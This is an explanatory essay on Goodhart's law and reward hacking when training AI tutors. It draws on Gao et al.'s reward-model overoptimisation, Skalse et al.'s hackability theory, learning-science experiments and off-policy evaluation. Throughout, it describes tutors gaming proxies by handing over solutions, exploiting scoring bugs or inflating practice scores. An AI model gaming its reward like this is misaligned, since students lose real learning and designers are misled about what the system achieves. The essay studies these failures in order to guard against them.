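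In causal failure, the tutor raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. For example, a tutor that hands over solutions produces right answers without the understanding they normally indicate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes her students' grades.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals. A student who wants to finish her homework may notice that three quick wrong answers bring up the full solution. When she copies it, the estimate of her mastery rises, so the tutor earns its reward and she can stop working.

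### Correcting for luck

The regressional case has a simple correction. Suppose designers have compared several policies and the best-looking one shows a gain of 0.5 standard deviations. Call the reliability of the measure the share of the variation in measured gains between policies that reflects real differences between them. If true gains and errors are both normally distributed and independent, and errors average zero, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reduces to

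$$E[\text{true gain} \mid \text{measured gain} = m] = \mu + \text{reliability} \times (m - \mu)$$

where μ is the average true gain across all policies. With a reliability of 0.6 and an average of zero, the expected true gain is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If the policies average a gain of 0.1, it is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.34.

Reliability depends on the size of the trial as well as the quality of the test. If true gains vary between policies with a standard deviation of 0.15, a comparison of two groups of 133 students has a reliability of about 0.6. With groups of 35, reliability drops to 0.28, and a measured gain of 0.5 implies an expected true gain of only 0.14. The best of 300 policies will usually show a larger measured gain than the best of three, but under these assumptions a measured gain of 0.5 has the same expected true value in either case.

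If the designers measured every policy equally well, the one with the highest score is still the best choice after the correction. Bayes' rule is enough to deal with this form of Goodhart's law, which is probably why *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat.

The correction is less safe if a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors weaken the measure only slightly. But if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, if most tutors have small errors but a few have found a bug in the answer checker that awards full marks for anything, a designer who looks only at the highest scores will mostly find tutors that exploit the bug.

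The proxy's error may also depend on the true gain. If a tutor gives away more of the answer to struggling students, the error is largest where students learn least. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a version of the theory that doesn't assume the error is independent of the true gain.

### Why a more precise test doesn't help

The causal case is worse because the error isn't random. We can write the measured gain as

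$$\text{measured gain} = \text{learned} + \text{told} + \text{random error}$$

where "told" is the part of the score that comes from the tutor giving answers away. More students and a longer test reduce the random error but leave the other two terms alone. If a tutor raises the score by 0.5 purely by telling, a trial with 70,000 students will estimate the gain very accurately at 0.5. The reliability is then almost 1, so the correction for luck leaves the figure at about 0.5, while the true gain is zero. All the extra precision has done is make the designers more confident in a wrong answer.

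A test in which the student works alone on new problems helps, because the tutor can't raise the score by supplying answers. If the tutor knew the questions beforehand, though, it could have given the student the answers during the lesson. Even new questions leave some shortcuts. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which may raise her students' scores on two different tests but is likely to make those scores less correlated with each other.

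### What a safe proxy would have to satisfy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer can optimise a proxy with no risk of making the true reward worse. Let J(π) be the return that policy π earns on average. A proxy is hackable if, among the available policies, there are two, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

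A proxy reward is hackable if one policy has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its return never lowers the true return.

Almost no useful proxy is unhackable if the tutor can choose at random between policies. An unhackable proxy must share a best policy and a worst policy with the true reward, since otherwise their rankings would conflict. We can rescale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. Suppose some other policy then scores 0.4 on the true reward and 0.7 on the proxy. A tutor that follows the best policy with probability 0.55 and the worst one otherwise scores 0.55 on both. This mixture scores higher than the other policy on the true reward but lower on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable.

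The same argument applies whenever a policy's two scores differ. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. A constant proxy is safe only because it gives every policy the same score.

This argument assumes the tutor can toss a coin at the start of the lesson and stick with the result. Skalse and colleagues prove the same conclusion for policies whose choices depend only on the current state. The conclusion also holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies with almost no randomness.

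Restricting the tutor to a finite list of policies changes the result. For any such list, as long as the policies differ in behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not give the same ranking as the true reward. The paper's example is a robot that cleans rooms, but the same reasoning applies to a tutor deciding which of three topics to teach (fractions, decimals and percentages), each worth one point of true reward. If the test covers only fractions and decimals, the proxy is unhackable over the eight possible choices. If it covers only fractions, the proxy is hackable because it ranks teaching fractions alone (true reward 1) above teaching decimals and percentages (true reward 2).

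The safe case would also fail if tutors could choose at random what to teach. With a test on fractions and decimals, a tutor that teaches fractions 60% of the time and nothing else has a proxy score of 0.6 and a true score of 0.6. A tutor that teaches fractions half the time and always teaches percentages has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true score of 1.5, so the worse tutor gets the higher proxy score.

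A designer could therefore write a few lesson plans and let training choose among them. But the theorem only guarantees that some safe proxy exists, and the designer's own proxy may not be one. With five plans there are ten pairs to check, and each check requires knowing the true reward of both plans. The best way to teach a given student may also be missing from the list.

Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, since a proxy can count as hackable because of policies that training may never find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

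*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. It starts from a base policy, such as the existing tutor, and requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. If the existing tutor produces a true gain of 0.2 standard deviations, a trained tutor that produces 0.1 has hacked its reward, but one that produces 0.25 has not, even if the proxy showed a gain of 1.0.

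*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a proxy and proves, under its assumptions, that a policy optimal for the corrected reward does no worse than the reference policy. This is a weak guarantee, and for a tutor it is unclear where the feedback would come from, since a teacher reading a dialogue can't tell what the student will remember next month either.

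### Rewarding one task among several

Economists studied the same problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts when only some are easy to measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills that the tests measured.

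In their model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and thinking skills, which no test measures. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is

$$\text{bonus} = B_1 - B_2 \times \frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the teacher's cost of effort, is how much effort she drops from thinking skills for each extra unit she puts into basic skills. The best bonus is therefore the value of the effort it adds minus the value of the effort it displaces.

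Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 1, an extra hour on thinking skills is worth 1.5, and each added hour on basic skills takes 0.8 hours away from thinking skills. The best bonus is 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 = −0.2, so the school should discourage work on basic skills even though it can measure that work perfectly. If teaching basic skills made thinking skills easier to teach, a negative number would replace the 0.8 and the best bonus would be larger than 1.

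Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage is best when thinking skills are essential and the teacher finds the two tasks equally tiring and can swap freely between them. Any bonus for basic skills would then move all her effort to them, and the work would lose its value. This result assumes that she will do some teaching without a bonus because she likes the job up to a point.

The displacement argument also applies to an AI tutor. It doesn't get tired, but it has a limited number of turns, and a turn used for drill can't be used for explanation. The fixed wage has no direct equivalent, because a program learns nothing from a constant reward. Perhaps the nearest equivalent is to train the tutor on good human teaching first and then apply only a weak reward, so that it keeps most of what it learned.

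Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes a model that closely fits the case of a tutor handing over solutions. An employee's measured output is the sum of useful work and manipulation, with no random error, and the employer values only the useful work. The stronger the bonus, the more the employer pays for manipulation. One of the lecture's real cases is Atlanta, where an investigation found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected students' answers.

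Teachers can teach to the test without cheating. Pollock's *Teaching to the Test* quotes a study of teacher incentives in Kenya. The teachers didn't come to school more often, but they held more exam-preparation sessions. Their pupils' scores rose at first, which on its own would have made the programme look like a success, but by the end they had fallen back to about the comparison group's level.

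A high correlation between scores and learning can also hide the damage. An article in Education Next gives the hypothetical example of every school spending three weeks on test preparation. Differences in scores would still closely match differences in achievement, but every school would have lost three weeks of useful teaching. Similarly, twenty tutors trained on the same proxy could all waste turns raising their scores on it while the proxy still ranked them correctly. To detect the loss, a designer would have to compare them with a tutor trained another way.

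### Over-optimising a reward model

The reward for a language model often comes from another trained model. This reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which reply they would prefer. If the reward model makes mistakes, the language model can learn to exploit them.

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 using models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to match its preferences. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and scored its outputs with both. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's scores kept rising.

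One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that says how far the distribution of replies has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of that number, the true score (the large model's) followed

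$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 replies. Picking the best of 60,000, as far as the experiment went, gives only 0.66. For reinforcement learning, the formula is d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

Random error of the kind in the 0.6 × 0.5 example can't explain the fall, because under those assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better might keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where length helps.

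Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A school or small company with a few hundred teacher ratings may therefore have too little data, although the threshold could differ for tutoring dialogues.

Gao and colleagues measured how far a reward model departs from the judge that labelled its data. Their experiment leaves out a second gap that matters for a tutor, between judged teaching quality and learning. Even a reward model that perfectly copied a teacher's preferences would reward teaching the teacher judged to be good, rather than learning.

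### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy drifts from a reference policy, as measured by KL divergence. In the 2022 experiments, this worked much like stopping the training early. It limited the drift but did not improve the true score for a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

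Limiting drift also assumes that the reference policy is good. Many language models are trained to be helpful assistants and readily give answers. If the reference tutor hands over the solution in half of its lessons, a tutor that does so every time need only have a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7, compared with about 10 for the best-of-60,000 replies. A penalty loose enough to allow useful learning could easily allow the tutor to hand over every solution too.

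*Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* cites, reports that a KL penalty also doesn't solve the problem when errors have heavy tails, meaning that rare errors can be huge. Suppose the reference tutor triggers a scoring bug in one lesson in a million, and each trigger earns a reward of 1,000 instead of the usual 1. A tutor that triggers it in one lesson in a hundred raises its average reward from 1 to about 11, with a KL divergence from the reference tutor of only 0.08. A reward with a fixed maximum, such as the share of test questions a student gets right, prevents this failure, but a bonus that can keep accumulating, such as one for every minute of engagement, does not.

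Designers can also use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging helps to the extent that the models' errors are independent. If each model has a reliability of 0.6, the average of four with independent errors has a reliability of 0.86. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of four reaches only 0.71, and adding more models cannot raise it above 0.75. Reward models trained on similar data probably share many errors. If they all give high scores to clear, complete solutions, the ensemble will reward the tutor for providing them, and the models' agreement will make the score look trustworthy. A rubric applied by several LLM judges has the same weakness.

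Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest replies during training directly addresses the extremal problem. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β d log k to the true score, up to some limit on k. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Retraining does not reduce regressional error, and every round needs new judgements.

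A designer can also stress-test the evaluator before training starts. One test is to change something in a dialogue that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the tutor's praise, and see whether the score changes. Another is to insert the full solution and check that the score falls. These tests can catch tricks the designer thinks of, but the tutor may learn others during training.

Automatic monitoring during training could catch some of those. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and ran them on 15,247 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other artificial environments. On the 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, 78% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 82% of the real cases. Their countermeasures reduced hacking by up to 54.6% in controlled scenarios but lowered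 performance by about 9%. They expect the trade-offs to be harder in practice.

Two of these detectors compare the proxy reward with the true one and raise an alarm when they diverge. This is easy in a game, where the program can calculate both. A tutor's designers would have to give at least some students unaided tests during training and wait for the results before trusting the proxy further.

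## Experiments on learners: when immediate success and lasting learning disagree

A proxy can mislead a tutor only when it diverges from learning. Psychologists have studied such cases in people for decades. They distinguish performance, which is what a student can do during practice or just after it, from learning, which is the lasting change that shows only later. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention (keeping knowledge for weeks, months or years) and transfer (applying it to tasks unlike those in the lesson) as two signs of learning.

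Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning versus performance*, call performance "often an unreliable index" of learning. People sometimes learn without visibly improving at a task, and their performance sometimes improves even though they haven't learned. Some ways of practising raise performance but reduce learning, so rewarding a tutor for practice scores would train it to use them.

### Rereading and self-testing

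In the first experiment in Roediger and Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), 120 students each read two short passages. They then reread one and wrote down what they could remember of the other, without feedback. Some took a final test five minutes later and recalled 81% of the ideas in the passage they had reread and 75% of those in the passage they had tested themselves on. Others took the final test after a week and recalled 42% of the ideas in the reread passage and 56% of those in the self-tested one.

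A tutor rewarded on the five-minute test would make students reread. Their scores would be six points higher on that test but fourteen points lower a week later. Students had no help during either test, so an end-of-lesson quiz isn't a safe reward just because students take it without help. Such a quiz probably ranks two teaching methods correctly if students forget at about the same rate after both, as they might after two versions of the same explanation. It fails when one method slows forgetting more.

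Spacing, which means spreading practice over time, causes a similar problem for practice accuracy. If a tutor sets five percentage problems in a row, the student will get most of the later ones right because the method is fresh in her mind. She will make more mistakes if the tutor spreads them over two weeks. Yet Bjork and Bjork (2019) explain in *Forgetting as the friend of learning* that longer gaps between study sessions substantially improve later recall, even though the student forgets more in each gap. Robert Bjork calls such obstacles desirable difficulties. Bjork (1999) warns that learners can be fooled by their own performance during training, and a learning algorithm given only practice scores would make the same mistake. Practice accuracy is a better guide when the tutors being compared use the same spacing and give the same amount of help.

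### Classes that feel productive

Students' own judgement of how much they have learned is no more reliable. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching large introductory physics courses at university. In active classes the students worked on problems themselves, and in passive ones they listened to lectures by experienced instructors. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less, so training a tutor on their ratings would have taught it to lecture.

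ANU's *Actively engaged students don't realise how much they're learning* lists the researchers' three explanations: lectures flow smoothly while active classes are messy, beginners are poor judges of their own learning, and students may not realise that struggling with something hard is part of how active learning works. The first should worry anyone who trains an LLM tutor on satisfaction, because language models are best at fluent explanation. More generally, Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) found that people often misunderstand how they learn and remember, which leads them to misjudge their progress and study badly.

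Results from other classrooms are mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in highly active classes felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little group activity. Students were not randomly assigned to these classes, so this is only an association. Allen and Baughman (2016) did randomise tutorial groups in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*. Students had more knowledge and confidence after the active version but gave no better evaluations, though only 39 answered the questionnaire.

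Medical students in a randomised cross-over trial felt that they had learned more in the active sessions. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* suggests that they may judge their learning better because they already had a degree and a year of medical school. Or they may simply have liked the sessions. A useful proxy has to fall when learning falls, and the trial doesn't show how these students would have rated an enjoyable session that taught them nothing. Satisfaction is probably safest as a proxy with experienced learners, and where the most effective method is also the more pleasant one.

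### Grades in this course and the next

An end-of-course exam seems a much sounder reward than a feeling. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, tested this measure at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors. Their data covered 10,534 students and 421 faculty members. The main analysis looked at introductory calculus, where all students followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam. Each professor marked one question for the whole year group, so a generous marker couldn't raise only his own students' scores. Students then had to take further courses that built on calculus, again with randomly assigned professors.

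For each calculus professor, Carrell and West estimated two effects: one on students' calculus grades and one on their grades in the later courses. Both were real but small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 0.05 standard deviations, whichever effect they looked at. But they were not the same professors. The share of a professor's effect on calculus grades that carried over into later courses is

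$$\rho = \frac{\text{Cov}(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)}{\text{Var}(\lambda_1)} = \frac{-0.0004}{0.0028} \approx -0.14$$

where λ₁ is the professor's effect on calculus grades and λ₂ the effect on later ones. If grades measured lasting knowledge perfectly, ρ would be close to 1.

The negative sign is not statistically significant. Carrell and West also report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' ranks on the two effects, but the variances in their model imply only about −0.15. The rank correlation can exaggerate a weak link because the ranks come from estimates that the model has already adjusted by pooling evidence. The safest reading is that professors who raised calculus grades did not thereby help their students later, and may have harmed them slightly.

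The results for experience point the same way. Associate and full professors were 0.69 standard deviations below lecturers in their effect on calculus grades and 0.70 above them in their effect on later courses. Student evaluations followed the calculus grades; their rank correlation was 0.36 with the effect on calculus and −0.31 with the effect on later courses. The professor who ranked last on later courses ranked seventh on calculus grades and sixth on evaluations, so a designer who combined exam scores with student ratings, hoping each would correct the other, would have rewarded him on both measures.

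Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Every professor had a copy of the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while the others covered more material. Students may also have picked up good or bad study habits. The first explanation suggests that a course exam is a better proxy when the teacher doesn't know the questions.

Exam gains do carry over in some settings. Carrell and West cite work on school teachers in which 20% of a teacher's effect on test scores survived into the following year, and other work in which about half survived for a year and none for two years in mathematics. Rewarding a tutor for those scores would still encourage some lasting learning, but the reward would overstate the gain left after just one year by a factor of two to five.

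### Practising with a chatbot

The experiments described so far concern human teaching and private study. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested an AI tutor on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions. In each session, students practised mathematics problems from their course and then took an exam without any resources. All students could use their notes and textbook while practising. One group also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window running GPT-4. Another had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to protect learning, written with teachers' input. A third group had no AI.

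Practice grades rose by 48% with GPT Base and by 127% with GPT Tutor. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as those without it. Someone judging by practice grades alone would therefore wrongly prefer GPT Base to no AI and expect a large benefit from GPT Tutor that didn't appear on the exam. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students with AI help were also too optimistic about how much they had learned.

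Unlike the rereading experiment, this one revealed the harm without a delay, because removing the help for an exam in the same session as the practice was enough. Handing over solutions is therefore easier to detect than a poor choice of spacing.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found something similar with adults and a newer model. Their first experiment gave people twelve fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then three more without it. The AI group solved 57% of the last three and the control group 74%. But the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve, and weak solvers with AI could meet that threshold by asking for answers. This excluded 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group, which probably widened the gap.

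In the second experiment, people took a short screening test before anyone had AI. Of the 585 who remained, those with AI solved 71% of the final problems and those without it solved 77%. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, less than half that in the first experiment, and people with AI were no longer clearly more likely to skip problems. The set-up also made it easy to put in little effort, because the assistant already had the solution to each problem and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

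People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Those who never used the AI solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had help from the AI. So part of these differences must come from the kind of person who chooses each way of working, and not from the hints themselves, even though the groups had done about equally well on the screening test.

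*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result. In the experiment, 211 American undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They were randomly assigned to work with or without access to AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than those who had not. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though this result is less certain (p = 0.068).

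The assisted essay was still a poor proxy for what individual students had learned. Contractor and Reyes read the students' chat logs and sorted the AI users by what they asked the AI to do. The figures below are differences from the control group, in standard deviations.

| How students used AI | Essay written with AI | Test straight after, without AI | Essay a week later, without AI | Test a week later, without AI |
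|---|---|---|---|---|
| To explain and assist | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| To do the work | 1.50 | 0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

A reward computed from the first essay would strongly favour the tutor that does the work. The test straight afterwards barely distinguishes it from a tutor that explains, and only the later results rank it last. But the last row covers only 9% of the AI users, about seven students, who had chosen to work that way. Apart from the fall in their essay scores, most of the figures in that row are too uncertain to rely on.

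One likely reason AI helped on average here but hurt in the other two trials is that Contractor and Reyes gave students an incentive to learn, with a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes for every correct test answer. Another is that all students had the same amount of time and most used all of it, so those with AI could spend more of it reading and searching. Homework usually has no minimum time. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the exam losses from AI were mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as their classmates without AI scored the same as those classmates.

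Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain from AI of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 earlier experiments, so the harm in the Turkish trial is not typical. They also found six experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of working with the same AI tool. Steering learners towards explanation and effort raised later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations in four of these experiments and made no clear difference in the other two. This is the most useful evidence for a designer, because it concerns something a policy can control and self-selection can't explain the results.

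Several smaller results are weak or null. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI improved people's play in a board game, but they had no reliable advantage once it was removed. Among the 97 participants, assisted and unassisted scores were correlated at −0.31, perhaps because weaker players relied on the AI more. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and varied the cost of asking for help. People improved most without AI and least when help cost little, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites one experiment that found neither a loss of skill nor any lasting benefit from assistance, and another in which programmers with AI access learned less about an unfamiliar software library.

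### Struggle and failure as methods

If extra difficulty can improve learning, a good tutor may have to accept lower scores during the lesson. Productive struggle means working at a problem that the student can't solve quickly but can make progress on. In productive failure, a method that the learning scientist Manu Kapur developed, students attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it, usually fail, and then get the explanation. The attempt makes them use what they already know and shows them the limits of that knowledge, which should help them see why the correct method works.

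Sinha and Kapur's *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (2021) pooled 53 studies that compared attempting problems before instruction with receiving instruction first. Attempting problems first had an average advantage of 0.36 standard deviations. The results favoured instruction first for pupils in the second to fifth grades and for general skills not tied to one subject. The better order therefore seems to depend on what the student already knows and can do.

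The main objection is that beginners can keep only a limited amount in mind at once. A student searching for a way forward may have no attention left to notice what the steps have in common. Deans for Impact, an American teacher-training organisation, recommends worked examples, which show each step of a solution, as one way to reduce this load, provided students think about why the steps work. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, worked solutions from ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% for people who had no help.

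This result is compatible with the harm from handing over solutions. A worked example solves one problem for the student so that she can solve the next one herself, while a tutor that hands over every solution leaves her nothing to solve alone. A rule that forbade solutions would prevent that harm, but it would also prevent worked examples.

The benefit of early struggle may also depend on what comes after it. In *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates answer questions with an AI's help before instruction. They then randomly assigned the students to spaced self-testing on a fixed schedule, spaced self-testing on an adaptive schedule, or self-directed study with AI support. How well the early gains lasted over seven weeks depended on how the later practice was organised. A reward based only on the first lesson would credit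 the pretest with a benefit that could last or fade depending on later lessons.

These findings don't justify rewarding a tutor for making students struggle. A student might get 40% of her practice problems right because they are well chosen and hard, or because the tutor explains badly. If low practice scores or refusals to help were rewarded, the tutor could earn the reward by setting impossible problems. A later test is needed to tell useful difficulty from useless difficulty, because practice data can't separate them.

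### Testing without help, later and on new problems

These experiments suggest basing the reward on a test that students take without help, after a delay, and on problems they haven't seen. Each requirement helps detect a different failure and has a different drawback.

Removing help is the easiest of the three and detects solution handover, the largest failure in the chatbot trials. It takes a few minutes at the end of a lesson, and recalling the material is itself good practice. The main difficulty is supervision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed students on a commercial mathematics platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared. On problems that AI can easily solve, they did worse when supervised but seemed to do better when unsupervised. An unsupervised online post-test would therefore have shown progress where there was a loss. Contractor and Reyes had two supervisors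 in each room and still found more rule-breaking among students who had been allowed AI. They estimate that it accounts for about a fifth of the immediate gain.

The tutor can't have given away the answers to new problems, but these problems still have to share a principle with the lesson. *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) notes that the benefits of self-testing carry over only when the later task requires students to reuse the principle. The reasonable target is near transfer, which means solving a new problem with the same structure as the one taught. This requires a large stock of questions that the tutor has never seen. A course with twelve skills would use up 540 questions in a school year if each of nine policy revisions were tested on five new questions per skill. The old and new policies need testing on the same batch, because a harder batch would make the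 new policy look worse than it is.

Delaying the test is the most expensive part of these experiments. Contractor and Reyes offered students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both. Of 211 students, 205 came back, and the payments came to about $10,000 for a delay of one week. The effect also shrinks during the delay, so detecting it takes more students. By the usual formula for 80% power, detecting their immediate gain of 0.28 standard deviations takes about 200 students per arm, and detecting the later gain of 0.21 takes about 360. Detecting an effect as small as the calculus professors' 0.05 would take more than 6,000. If only 60% of students returned, as could easily happen on a free website, the 360 would rise to about 600, and the comparison would be biased if one tutor's weaker students were more likely to stay away.

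Few projects run such demanding experiments. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of LLM tutoring. Only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task, and even fewer tested transfer or delayed retention. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-month trial in Taipei with an unassisted final exam. It cites a review in which the typical experiment had about 35 students per arm.

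A designer can save money by using the delayed test only for decisions that need it. An unaided quiz on new problems at the end of the lesson is often enough to show whether a tutor gives too much away. Choices about review, spacing and self-testing need the delayed test, because an immediate test can rank the options in the wrong order. Giving the delayed test to a random tenth of the students would keep down the cost of each round, but because each policy needs 360 tests, the tutor would have to teach 3,600 students under each one.

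## Policies learned from classroom records and tested on students

Testing students weeks after a lesson is impractical to repeat for every new policy, but universities already have records of students whom a tutor taught and then tested. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on these records without teaching more students, so the reward can be a real student's test result. However, the records show only what happened after the old tutor's decisions, so the designer has to estimate what would have happened after different ones.

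### From logs to a policy

Deep Thought is a tutor that teaches logic proofs to undergraduates at North Carolina State University. It has six levels of three or four problems each. The first level is a pre-test. In the other five, the tutor decides before each problem whether the student should solve it or study a worked example, and the last problem of each level is a quiz without help. In *Exploring Induced Pedagogical Strategies Through a Markov Decision Process Framework*, Shen, Mostafavi and colleagues trained policies for these decisions on the logs of 306 students for whom the tutor had decided at random.

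Logs are much more useful when the tutor made its decisions at random. If the old tutor had shown worked examples only to struggling students, worked examples would be associated with low scores in the logs even if the examples helped. When the tutor chooses at random, similar students receive both options, and a designer can compare how they did afterward.

Training begins with choosing the features that describe a student's situation, such as the time she spent on the last problem. Deep Thought records 133 of them. Even if each had only two values, they would make about 10⁴⁰ possible states, while the 306 students worked on only about 7,250 problems in total. One of the policies therefore uses seven features with two values each, or 128 states. The algorithm counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and averages the rewards that followed. It uses these figures to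 calculate the value Q of every action in every state, and the policy picks the action with the higher value. This policy has rules for only 86 of its 128 states, because the other 42 never occurred in the logs.

The most direct reward is the student's normalised learning gain, g. The last decision in her log earns g, and every other decision earns zero. Shen and colleagues describe an early success with this kind of delayed reward in Cordillera, a tutor that teaches physics through conversation. Cordillera first made random decisions, and the policy trained on those records led to higher normalised learning gains than earlier policies.

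Deep Thought's designers couldn't use this reward because the pre-test and the final exam covered different concepts, and because they had no exam scores for the students in the training logs. They used scores on the level quizzes instead, because the quiz problems closely resembled those on the exam.

### Estimating a policy's value before using it

Testing a new policy on students takes a semester, and a bad one wastes their time. Off-policy evaluation uses records collected under a different policy to estimate how well the new one would do.

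The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the students whose lessons happened to look like those the new policy would have given. With n students in the logs, the estimated value of a new policy π is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,g_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where g_i is the gain of student i, b is the old tutor's policy, and the product runs over the T decisions the tutor made for that student. Suppose the old tutor showed a worked example half the time and the new policy would show one 70% of the time. With a single decision, a student who saw a worked example gets a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and one who solved the problem gets 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The weighted average then estimates what the new mixture would achieve. It is right on average whatever the truth about how students learn, provided the old tutor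 sometimes took every action that the new policy might take.

The trouble comes from multiplying the weights. Over 20 decisions, a student whose lessons always matched the new policy's preference gets a weight of 1.4²⁰, or about 840, while one whose lessons never matched gets almost zero. A few students then decide the whole estimate. In this example, the number of students that the logs are effectively worth is roughly

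$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1.16^{\,T}}$$

because the square of one decision's weight averages 0.5 × 1.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 1.16. With 20 decisions, 306 students are worth about 16, and the standard error of the estimate is a quarter of a standard deviation. With 40 decisions they are worth less than one.

A policy that always picks the same action in a given state is even harder to evaluate. A student's log contributes to the estimate only if the random tutor made all 20 choices the new policy would have made, which happens for about one student in a million. With 306 students, the estimate will almost certainly be zero.

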